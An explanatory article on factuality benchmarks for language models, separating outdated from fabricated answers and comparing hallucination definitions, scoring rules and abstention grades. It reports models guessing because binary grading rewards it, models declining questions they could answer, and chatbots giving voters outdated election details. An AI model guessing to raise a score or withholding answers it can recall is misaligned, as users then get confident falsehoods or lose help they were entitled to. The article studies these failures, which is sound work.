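# Outdated Answers and Hallucinated Answers in Factuality Benchmarks

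## What separates an outdated answer from a fabricated one

A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of text that can then produce text of its own, including answers to factual questions. Its parametric knowledge is what it can recall without searching the web or reading a document. This knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers use factuality benchmarks to measure how much of what a model recalls is correct. Each benchmark is a list of questions with reference answers, and a person or a program compares the model's replies with those answers.

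A model's training cutoff is the latest date that its training data cover well, which can differ from the date its developer states. Footballers change clubs and companies replace their chief executives after the cutoff, but the model's weights stay the same. A model can miss a question by giving an answer that used to be right, by giving one that was never right, or by saying that it does not know. A benchmark may score all three as zero, but they have different causes, and newer training data will do little for a model that invents answers.

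### One question, several replies

*DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) checks models against dated lists of answers. It illustrates the problem by asking which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. The list for this question comes from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers keep up to date. It gives Real Madrid from 2009 to 2018, Juventus from 2018 to 2021, Manchester United from 2021 to 2022, and the Saudi club Al-Nassr from 2023 on. The last entry still holds. On 5 December 2026, The National's *SPL* (2026) reported his 988th goal, in an Al-Nassr win over Al Qadsiah.

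A time-sensitive question is one whose correct answer changes over time, like this one. Its answer timeline lists every correct answer, past and present, with the start and end date of each. Marking a reply also requires an evaluation date, the date at which the answer must be true. The marks below use 5 December 2026 as the evaluation date.

| Reply | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Nassr | Correct | On the timeline, and current |
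| Juventus | Outdated answer | Correct until 2021, wrong now |
| Los Angeles Lakers | Unmatched answer | Nowhere on the timeline |
| "I don't know" | Abstention | Gives no answer |
| "Juventus, but he may have moved since" | Hedged answer | Gives an answer, with a warning |

Mousavi and colleagues use the Lakers as their example, and they call that reply "irrelevant" rather than fabricated. This label makes sense because the model may have invented the answer or learned it from a false statement in its training data. If a gossip site once announced a transfer that never took place, a model could repeat the story and name a club Ronaldo never played for without making anything up. If the reply is Inter Milan, the model has confused him with another Ronaldo, the Brazilian striker, who did play there.

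A fabricated answer is a specific answer that was never correct and that the model produced without support. It is one kind of unmatched answer. The timeline can show that an answer was never correct, but not whether the model had support for it.

A model can give an outdated answer for two reasons. A model whose training data end in 2020 answers Juventus because its data contain nothing newer. A model whose data run to 2024 has almost certainly been trained on text about both clubs, so if it still answers Juventus, it ranks the old answer above the new one. The second case is a parametric temporal conflict.

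### Whether an outdated answer is a hallucination

Researchers took the word "hallucination" from psychology and have never quite agreed on what it covers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces it back to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers extended it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. A model answering from memory has no source document, and the dispute over outdated answers began when many researchers used "the facts" instead.

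The distinction between outdated and fabricated answers is far from settled. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five large conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of these papers define the term as a confident or plausible error.

The broad reading counts every plausible falsehood. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, adopt it for HaluEval 2.0, a benchmark of 8,770 questions from medicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge. They divide hallucination into six types:

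- entity error, such as a wrong name or date;
- relation error, such as putting two people's births in the wrong order;
- incompleteness, as when a request for ten books yields eight;
- outdatedness;
- overclaim, a statement broader than the evidence;
- unverifiability, such as a book that no catalogue lists.

Li and colleagues use "outdatedness" for content that was once correct but no longer is. Their example is a model that names Donald Trump as president of the United States when the answer was Joe Biden. Such a label means little without its evaluation date, because the correct answer can change again. Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the reply they marked as a hallucination is now correct, even from a model that has learned nothing since 2020.

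Human labellers assigned the six types to replies on a sample of 1,000 questions, but the hallucination rates don't distinguish between the types. For those rates, GPT-4 split each reply into factual statements and judged each one true, false or unknown, and every false statement counted equally. GPT-4 relied on its own knowledge, which also has a cutoff, so it would judge an outdated statement true if the statement matched its own outdated knowledge.

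Other papers also count "Juventus" as a hallucination, though for different reasons. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines "factuality hallucination" as a discrepancy with verifiable facts about the world. It says that a model asked about events past its cutoff will often either invent something or give an answer that was once right, and it puts both under one heading. Its example is an invented answer, that Michelle Obama had announced her candidacy for president in 2024. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes instructions for an automatic judge to label any confident answer a hallucination if it conflicts with the reference answer on an entity or a value. The judge would therefore label "Juventus" a hallucination when the reference answer is "Al-Nassr". *Do Large Language Models Know What They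 Don't Know II?* (2026) also uses "hallucination" broadly, but it puts questions about outdated knowledge in their own category, so those errors can be counted separately.

There is a decent case for the broad reading. Someone who asks where Ronaldo plays and is flatly told "Juventus" has received a false statement with no reason to doubt it, and its origin makes no difference to them. The broad reading is also practical, since anyone with an up-to-date reference can apply it.

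*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates factuality from hallucination. It defines factuality as agreement with the world, and hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or input. A hallucination is "intrinsic" if it contradicts the input, and "extrinsic" if it is inconsistent with the training data and the input neither supports nor refutes it. For example, a model with a September 2023 cutoff is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is wrong, because Paris held the Games in 2024, but it isn't a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data. By contrast, a model hallucinates if it describes the unique collection of novels at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

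Their main argument is that the two failures need different remedies. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces fabrication but adds no knowledge, whereas supplying documents does add knowledge. If one score covers both failures, a developer cannot tell which remedy worked. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made a similar distinction two years earlier, treating hallucination and outdated information as separate topics under factuality. It classes "I don't know" as neither factual nor hallucinated.

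Under the narrow reading, an answer that some part of the training data supports is not a hallucination, a consequence Bang and colleagues openly accept. This excludes outdated answers, but also the gossip site's invented transfer and any popular error that enough web pages repeat. A model could therefore make many factual errors while rarely hallucinating.

Much of this disagreement is about the choice of reference world, which most authors leave unstated. Liu and colleagues require an evaluator to specify the reference world, which determines what is true, along with a view, which is the part of that world relevant to the input, and a conflict policy, which determines what happens when sources disagree. A reply hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. "Ronaldo plays for Juventus" is a hallucination if the reference is the world of 5 December 2026, but not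 if it is a body of text that ends in 2020. The scheme does not specify which world to pick, but it shows how Li and colleagues and Bang and colleagues can agree on every fact about a reply and still label it differently.

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a different line, sorting failures on its 9,448 items by the stage that went wrong. A knowledge error means that the model has stored incorrect or outdated information, while knowledge missing means that it lacks the information the question requires. The other two classes are reasoning errors and failures to follow instructions. Outdated facts therefore share a class with false ones, separate from missing knowledge, which can lead a model to invent an answer. This is sensible as a theory of causes, because fixing a knowledge error requires correcting what the model has stored, whereas fixing missing knowledge requires adding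 to it.

A time-sensitive question can involve both outdated and missing knowledge. The model with data up to 2020 stores an outdated club and lacks the current one. In their appendix, Wu and colleagues classify "timely knowledge", which covers recent events and facts that keep changing, as missing knowledge, and conflicting stored versions of one fact as knowledge error. Their classifier uses only the question and the reference answer, not a model's reply, so the label describes what an item is meant to test. If a model gives an outdated answer to one of the 275 timely items, the failure adds to the rate for missing knowledge, just as an invented answer would. The published rates for Claude Opus 4.5, 13.80% on knowledge error and 6.35% on missing knowledge, therefore cannot be read as rates of outdated and fabricated answers.

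Kim and colleagues classify errors by the model's behaviour, and they reserve "hallucination" for confident wrong answers. They repeat the question with different wording and settings, without adding hints. If any version gets the right answer, the knowledge was accessible, and they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation, a term from clinical psychology for false memories that fill a gap. If none does but the model expresses doubt at least once, they class the error as uncertainty, not hallucination.

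### Three hard cases

The definitions differ most clearly in how they classify borderline replies. A model might answer "Juventus" after reading about both clubs, or guess and happen to name a former club. It might also present an old fact as current, such as by saying that France, the 2018 champion, won the 2022 World Cup.

| Definition | Both answers in the training data | Guess that hits a former answer | Old fact moved to a new date |
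|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Hallucination (outdatedness) | Hallucination (outdatedness) | Hallucination (outdatedness), by their own example |
| Bang and colleagues | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination, if any training text has the old fact | Hallucination, if no training text makes the claim |
| Wu and colleagues | Knowledge error | Knowledge missing | Knowledge missing |
| Kim and colleagues | Semantic illusion, if rewording brings out the new answer | Confabulation, if no version brings out the answer or any doubt | Confabulation, on the same condition |

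When the training data contain both answers, Li and colleagues can still classify the older one easily, although the main cause they give for outdatedness, training text that stops too early, does not apply. Bang and colleagues need a rule for training data that contradict themselves, and theirs is lenient, since support from any part of the data is enough. Liu and colleagues would call this a conflict policy. Under a policy that favours the most recent document, "Juventus" would contradict the training data and count as a hallucination. The criterion of consistency with training data does not favour either policy. The choice matters because this case is not unusual for a model with a recent cutoff, which has been trained on many years of text about the same people and offices.

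Kim and colleagues have the most informative test here, which asks the same question in different wordings. If a model answers Juventus to one wording and Al-Nassr to another, it can produce the new answer, which is good evidence of a parametric temporal conflict. A model that answers Juventus every time is less informative, because the new answer may be absent from the model, or present but not elicited by the wordings tried. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their confabulation rate as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge, since more rewording can only lower the rate.

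Suppose a model with no usable memory of Ronaldo's career guesses a famous club and happens to pick Real Madrid. The answer is outdated in the sense that he once played there, but the model only guessed it. A definition based solely on whether the answer was once true cannot distinguish this guess from a remembered fact. The wording used by Bang and colleagues does not help much either, because the training data may well contain the old fact even if the model retained nothing of it. The classes of Wu and colleagues would allow us to classify the answer correctly if we could look inside the model and confirm that it had no memory of the fact.

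How often a wrong guess looks outdated depends on the question. If a model guesses evenly among *k* plausible answers, one of them current and *m* of them former, then *m*/(*k* − 1) of its wrong guesses will look outdated. For Ronaldo's club, with a hundred plausible answers and the three former clubs that Mousavi and colleagues list, that share is 3/99, or about 3%. Real guesses lean towards famous clubs, so the share would be higher in his case. If the question is which party governs a country where two parties alternate in power, *k* is 2 and *m* is 1, so every wrong guess looks outdated. The "outdated" label is therefore trustworthy when there are many possible answers and few former ones, but it deserves very little trust on questions with two options.

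The World Cup reply, Li and colleagues' second example of outdatedness, does not fit their definition. Asked who won the 2022 tournament, the model replies that France won the match 4–2, for its second title. Those details come from the 2018 final. Argentina won in 2022, so the reply was never true. France is a former answer on the timeline for "who holds the World Cup?", but it does not appear on the timeline for "who won in 2022?", so the reply is unmatched. The model attached a real event to a date for which it had no information. That is closer to invention than to staleness, and if the model's data stop before the tournament, Bang and colleagues would be right to call it an extrinsic hallucination.

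The paper's own Olympics example, however, shows that the distinction is narrow. "The most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo" is also a claim about the present, and text from 2023 could not confirm what was true in late 2024. The paper excuses this answer because the training data contain sentences just like it that were true when written. The data would contain no such sentence for "as of December 2024, the most recent Games were in Tokyo". Similarly, if a model says of Ronaldo, "As of December 2026 he plays for Juventus", the club is outdated, and the date adds a claim that was never true.

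An outdated reply can also be true if it states the date of its information. Wang and colleagues list, as a case of outdated information, a version of ChatGPT that was asked when Russia attacked Kyiv. It answered that as of its last update, in September 2021, Russia had launched no such attack. This was true and told the reader how old the information was, but it did not answer the question, since the attack came in February 2022. The statement becomes false if a grader removes the date before comparing it with the reference answer.

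### Which definition works without the training data

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, and developers of the leading models do not publish theirs. This is the biggest problem for the definition with the best argument behind it. Bang and colleagues work around it in two ways. To test facts that a model should have seen, they draw questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. For facts that no model can have seen, they ask about things that do not exist. Both methods are reasonable, but neither settles what a model has seen about facts that change over time. Outsiders do not know whether the training data included a page about Ronaldo's move to Saudi Arabia, or how many pages still had him in Turin.

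Wu and colleagues face a similar obstacle because their classes refer to what a model has stored. As a substitute, they use material from March to November 2025, after the cutoffs of most of the models they tested. They concede that they cannot rule out contamination where a developer has not disclosed the cutoff. The re-asking test requires no training data, only the model and, by Kim and colleagues' estimate, about ten rewordings of each question. But it does not distinguish outdated answers from invented ones. By this test, a model with data up to 2020 that always answers "Juventus" and a model that always answers "Lakers" are both confabulating.

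Under the remaining, historical criterion, an answer is outdated if it was once correct but is wrong at the evaluation date. Li and colleagues define outdatedness this way, and one can use their definition without accepting their view that outdated answers are hallucinations. Mousavi and colleagues apply it using only a public list of answers with dates. The criterion misclassifies a guess that happens to match a formerly correct answer, and it requires care about which timeline a question refers to. But anyone can check its classifications, and they don't depend on the model's training data.

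The criterion can identify outdated and unmatched answers, but not fabricated ones. To call an answer fabricated, a benchmark would need evidence from the training data or from inside the model that the model had no support for it. A fabricated answer was by definition never correct, so if the timeline is complete, it is always counted as unmatched. The fabrication rate then can't be higher than the unmatched rate, and errors from false sources and mixed-up names make up an unknown part of the difference.

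## How scoring rules merge different failures

A dated list of answers lets a benchmark tell a former answer from one that was never correct. Many benchmarks have no such list. They give each reply a mark and average the marks, so what a reader can learn depends on which kinds of reply share a mark. Three imaginary models show the effect. Each answers the same 100 time-sensitive questions:

| Model | Correct | Outdated | Fabricated | Abstained |
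|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Model A fails mostly by giving outdated answers, and Model B mostly by making answers up. Model C makes up far fewer answers than Model B and declines to answer far more often. The "fabricated" column relies on information that a real benchmark would not have.

### Right or wrong

Binary grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. The average is the model's accuracy. All three models have an accuracy of 60%, although they fail in different ways.

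Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading also encourages models to guess. If a model's answer has probability *q* of being correct, giving it earns *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q* points on average. Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever *q* is above zero. They prove that abstaining is never among the best replies, whatever the model believes about the correct answer, because a binary grader marks at least one possible reply correct, so at least one reply must have some chance of earning the point.

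"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its authors, as a running example. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the date three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and gave three different wrong dates. A date picked at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under binary grading a guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

The same arithmetic applies to outdated answers. Suppose a model's data end in 2020, and it estimates a one in five chance that Ronaldo is still at Juventus six years later. Answering "Juventus" scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Binary grading therefore discourages models from saying that their knowledge may be old, just as it discourages them from saying that they have none.

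Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores replies from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still place "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains invented details. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination benchmarks will not help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, because developers tune their models to do well on those.

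The arithmetic is hard to dispute. The claim about developers is a plausible hypothesis about incentives, but its support is the survey of benchmarks rather than an experiment that trained models under different scoring rules.

Grading explains only why errors survive the later stages of training. The errors begin in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The paper gives several causes. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and found one. Some problems, such as breaking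 a good cipher, are too hard for any computer. A prompt may also differ too much from the training text, as when someone asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Finally, the training text contains falsehoods, and models repeat them.

Outdated answers fit this list awkwardly. The paper's mathematical model classifies every statement as valid or erroneous, without dates, and its main results assume that the training data contain only valid statements. "Ronaldo plays for Juventus" was valid when journalists wrote it but is an error in a 2026 evaluation. It could be classed as false training text or as a mismatch between training and test, but nobody wrote anything false and the question is ordinary. Rarity does not explain the error either, because newspapers mentioned Ronaldo's move to Juventus thousands of times, and Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom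 get frequently mentioned facts wrong.

### Correct, incorrect, not attempted

The obvious repair is to give abstention a grade of its own. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, did this for SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and assigns one of three grades:

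- correct, if the reply contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it;
- incorrect, if the reply contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge;
- not attempted, if the reply neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it.

Under these rules, the answer "Juventus, but he may have moved since" counts as incorrect and gets no credit for the warning. Recognising an abstention in free text is a separate problem, and this section assumes for now that the grader can do it.

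SimpleQA condenses the three grades into an F-score, also called F1. Let *c*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, incorrect and abstaining replies. The share of all questions answered correctly is *c*/(*c* + *i* + *a*), and the share of attempted questions answered correctly is *c*/(*c* + *i*). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the smaller number:

F1 = 2 / [(*c* + *i* + *a*)/*c* + (*c* + *i*)/*c*] = *c* / (*c* + *i* + *a*/2)

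In the simplified form, an abstention adds half as much to the denominator as a wrong answer does. Model C scores 60/87.5, or about 0.69, while Models A and B both score 60/97.5, or about 0.62. The score distinguishes the model that declines from the two that don't, but it does not distinguish A's 30 outdated answers from B's 30 invented answers.

F1 still rewards some guessing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by guessing when it is only 50% sure. Under the simplified formula, the threshold is even lower. Replacing one abstention with a guess that has probability *q* of being right adds *q* to the numerator on average and ½ to the denominator, which raises F1 whenever *q* is more than half the current F1. For Model A, any guess with more than a 31% chance of being right improves the score on average.

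The choice of scoring rule can change which model looks better. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and declined 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and declined 35%. GPT-4o leads by about nine points on accuracy and about three on F1, 38.4 to 35.0. If the score were the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, Claude would lead, with about −7 to GPT-4o's −23.

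These figures include almost no outdated answers, because Wei and colleagues limited SimpleQA to questions whose answers should never change. They would reject "Who is Meredith's partner in Grey's Anatomy?", since a new season could change the answer, but accept the same question about season 13. They did not let question writers simply add "as of 2023", which they thought contrived. Automated checks flagged answers that might change, and a second person answered each question independently and confirmed that its answer would stay the same. Every question also had to be answerable by the end of 2023, to allow a fair comparison of models with cutoffs from then on.

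This is a sensible way to keep a benchmark usable for years. It also means that each question's timeline has a single entry, so a wrong answer cannot match a former one. One question is who received a certain engineering award in 2010. If a model names the previous year's winner, its answer is unmatched, like the World Cup reply about France. Apart from the roughly 3% of items that Wei and colleagues estimate to be faulty, the number of answers SimpleQA grades "incorrect" is therefore close to the number of unmatched answers.

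The score therefore gives no information about outdated answers. Running SimpleQA on the same model in 2024 and 2026 would produce about the same result, even though much more of what the model learned would be out of date by 2026. A developer could halve the "incorrect" rate without reducing the number of outdated answers users receive.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up the benchmark without changing this. They found that 119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed, rebalanced the topics and kept 1,000 difficult items. Models answer without search, so the test measures parametric knowledge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 in their 2025 comparison, at 55.6.

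SimpleQA Verified changes how borderline replies are graded. The original grader had trouble with a reply that an astronomer could classify 180 stars an hour when the reference answer was 200, so numerical questions now have an explicit range of acceptable answers. The benchmark keeps SimpleQA's three grades and F1 formula, and its questions are still selected from a set with fixed answers. A good result is therefore evidence that a model recalls obscure, permanent facts and doesn't guess too often, but not that it is reliable about facts that change.

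### A penalty for wrong answers

Penalty scoring goes further by making a wrong answer worse than no answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. An answer with probability *q* of being correct then earns *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) on average, which is above zero only if

*q* > *k*/(*k* + 1)

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 80% with a penalty of 4 and to 90% with a penalty of 9. Binary grading has no penalty (*k* = 0), so any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

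Kalai and colleagues write the same rule in reverse, choosing a confidence target *t* and setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). A target of 0.75 therefore requires a penalty of 3 (the paper lists it as 2, which does not match its formula). They want benchmarks to state the target in the instructions, as some human exams do. If the target is hidden, a model that often abstains and one that usually answers may both be following sensible policies for different assumed penalties. Stating the target gives every model the same best policy, which is to answer when confidence is above the target and otherwise abstain.

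The company Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1 in its Omniscience Index. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the underlying test, 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With *p* for the number of partially correct replies,

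Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index runs from −100 to 100. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered slightly more questions correctly (39%, against 36% for Claude). A model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but reply that no real model came close, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. Still, a model that knows nothing and abstains every time gets the same score as one that is right and wrong equally often, so it makes sense that they publish accuracy next to the index.

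Penalties can also change the ranking of commercial products. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) used *k* = 4 to compare three systems that look up documents before they answer. Google's system had the highest accuracy, at 96.8% against 94.8% for OpenAI's. With the penalty, OpenAI's led by 0.862 to 0.793, because it declined more and made fewer mistakes. Part of that gap comes from an additional rule that counts even a true answer as wrong if the supplied documents don't contain it. Without that rule, the scores would be roughly 0.87 and 0.85, so OpenAI's system would still lead, but only slightly. Even the published gap narrowly misses the paper's corrected threshold for statistical significance. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires all work for CustomGPT.ai, but its own system came third, so bias in its favour is less of a worry.

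For the three imaginary models, the rules give these results:

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary accuracy | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 | Half the current F1, so 31% for A and B, 34% for C |
| Omniscience Index (*k* = 1) | 25 | 25 | 45 | 50% |
| Total points with *k* = 4 | −80 | −80 | 0 | 80% |
| Total points with *k* = 9 | −255 | −255 | −75 | 90% |

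A larger penalty widens the gap between C's score and the other two, but A and B tie at any penalty. Each has 35 wrong answers, and the rule penalizes every wrong answer equally.

Models A and B both score 25, so their scores don't show which remedy each one needs. If perfect new training data turned every outdated answer into a correct one, A's index would rise to 85, but B's would reach only 35. If training instead taught both models to abstain wherever they now fabricate, A's index would rise to 30 and B's to 55. Real remedies are much less clean than these.

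Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer fully correctly. The rate is 87.5% for both A and B, although A fabricated 5 answers and B fabricated 30. The formula counts every wrong answer, although the name suggests only fabricated ones, so it fits the broad definition of "hallucination" that Li and colleagues adopt.

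It is hard to tell how much this affects the real index. Jackson and colleagues draw their questions from current versions of their sources where they can. They estimate that the information needed for the answer first became public in 2025 for fewer than 2% of the questions, so few answers are too recent for the models to have learned. But this estimate does not cover how many questions once had a different answer. If a legal time limit changed in 2019, a model trained in 2025 could still give the old one, and the index would record it as incorrect, like any other wrong answer.

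Kalai and colleagues recognise the general problem, calling correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy" because errors differ in seriousness and the three categories are incomplete. They defend it as better than a false dichotomy, which is fair for their purpose. They are concerned with whether a model should answer at all, and the probability of being right is enough to decide that, but finding out why an answer was wrong requires a further grade.

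### Wrong or outdated voting information

Some tests outside academic benchmarks also count outdated and inaccurate answers together. Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots and AI search products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were "outdated or inaccurate". The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

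Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that a separate comparison with the web version gave similar results. Neither point helps identify the kinds of errors Claude made. In one case, Claude gave a voter in Michigan registration deadlines later than the real ones. The dates could have come from an earlier election or another state, or Claude could have made them up.

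The other figures NPR reports divide the errors by their consequences and clarity. For example, 5.9% of the logistics answers could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. NPR gives no separate figure for outdated answers. The nonprofit's own announcement, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), also pairs "inaccurate" with "outdated". According to the announcement, the study covered 151,872 answers, which is enough to support a breakdown, but it is unclear whether the full report, *AI Midterms Part 2*, contains one.

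Another study of the same subject shows that graders can separate outdated answers from other inaccurate ones. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they asked each model 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states. Before grading, they wrote out full answers from official sources. Analysts then marked each reply as accurate, incomplete, outdated, "verifiably inaccurate (not outdated)" or declined. A reply counted as outdated if it presented an earlier election's arrangements, or the old version of a recently changed law, as current.

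In English, 6% of the replies were outdated and another 6% were inaccurate in other ways. A combined figure of 12% would have hidden how much the rate of outdated replies varied between models, with DeepSeek V4 Pro's reaching 20%. These rates probably overstate the problem for the country as a whole, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly for their recent rule changes. They also put each question to each model only once.

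The separate grades also helped the researchers work out what had gone wrong. Five of the six models told Arizona voters they had five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature on a ballot. That was the old deadline, and the 2026 rule allowed five calendar days. Accuracy in Arizona was mediocre for every model, and the researchers inferred that up-to-date information was hard to find online. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggested that some models were better at handling complicated rules. Election officials can help with outdated answers by updating their websites, but they can't do much about a model's trouble with complicated rules.

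Even this scheme groups some different failures together. Its "not outdated" category covers both invented requirements and replies that turn a conditional rule into an absolute one. Some replies are also hard to classify. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the 2026 election as November 4 instead of November 3, and the study discusses this among the inaccurate replies. The model may have invented the date, or it may have reused the 2025 date, since Election Day fell on November 4 that year.

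## Abstentions and hedged answers

Even when a benchmark grades abstentions separately, that grade can cover very different replies. In Wei and colleagues' grading examples, SimpleQA's "not attempted" grade covers "I don't know", a request to clarify which Obama the question means, a suggestion to search the internet, and a reply that names only one of Barack Obama's two daughters. Whether such a reply is a success depends on why the model did not answer.

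### Four reasons for not answering

| Reason the model gives | Right when | A failure when |
|---|---|---|
| It does not know the fact | It cannot recall the fact | It can recall the fact |
| The event falls after its cutoff | Its data do not cover the event | It can recall the event anyway |
| The question has no answer | Nobody could answer it as asked | The question is sound |
| A policy forbids an answer | The policy is reasonable and applies | The question is harmless |

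Benchmark scores rarely show how often a model says "I don't know" about a fact it can recall. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 did not attempt 64.5% of the questions, compared with 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted, at 54.1% and 55.9%. Claude may have declined only questions it would have got wrong, or it may have withheld many correct answers. A researcher could find out by asking it to guess on the questions it declined, or by rewording them as Kim and colleagues do.

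A model's official cutoff is a poor guide to what it can recall. Declining a question because of the cutoff avoids guessing about events the training data do not cover, but it can also withhold a correct answer. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) tested models on FreshQA, a benchmark of questions about current facts. GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the questions whose answers change quickly, and ChatGPT refused 16%. Both models had an official cutoff of September 2021. Yet when the researchers asked ChatGPT in April 2023 when Russia had invaded Ukraine, it correctly answered 24 February 2022.

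A grader also has to distinguish a reply that the model has no information about an event from a claim that the event has not happened. A model whose training data end in 2023 can truthfully say that it has no information about the results of the 2024 Paris Olympics. If it says that the Games have not taken place yet, it has given an outdated answer, although the reply may look like an abstention.

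Questions can be unanswerable for several reasons. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, sort them into three groups:

- nobody knows the answer, as with the winner of the 2030 World Cup;
- the premise is false, as in "How many eggs do tigers lay?";
- the question leaves out something essential, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

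Nine models without search tools correctly abstained on an average of 65.0% of the unknown-answer questions and 69.6% of the false-premise questions. They did so on only 27.7% of the underspecified questions, and usually answered these without asking for clarification.

Some questions are unanswerable only for a time. The World Cup question will become answerable in 2030. A FreshQA question about how much longer the basketball player Brittney Griner would spend in a Russian prison became unanswerable when her release in 2022 made its premise false. A model trained only on data from before her release would miss the false premise because its knowledge is outdated, not because it fails to check premises.

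A refusal on policy grounds does not show whether the model could have answered correctly. A model might refuse to give a private person's home address whether or not the address was in its training data. That refusal is right, but refusing to name a head of state because the question sounds political would be a failure. SimpleQA would grade both refusals as "not attempted", the same grade it would give a model that abstains because it cannot answer. None of the benchmarks in this section reports policy refusals separately.

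### Likely to be wrong, or impossible to answer

Many systems abstain when the model's estimated confidence in its answer is too low. This assumes that low confidence identifies both answers that are probably wrong and questions that nobody should answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested that assumption on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

The questions came from SelfAware, a dataset that mixes ordinary factual questions with questions that have no determinate answer, such as philosophical ones. Each model answered up to 300 questions, half of them unanswerable. Wagner then sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those that were unanswerable. The confidence measure came from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. A second score came from a simple classifier that Wagner trained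 to predict whether a question was answerable, using the model's hidden state (the internal numbers it had computed by the end of the question).

The average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standardized units, show the pattern:

| Question | Answer confidence | Answerability score from the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

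Confidence separates correct answers from wrong answers and unanswerable questions, but it hardly separates the last two from each other. The answerability score identifies the unanswerable questions, though it is nearly the same for right and wrong answers. The other four models showed much the same pattern.

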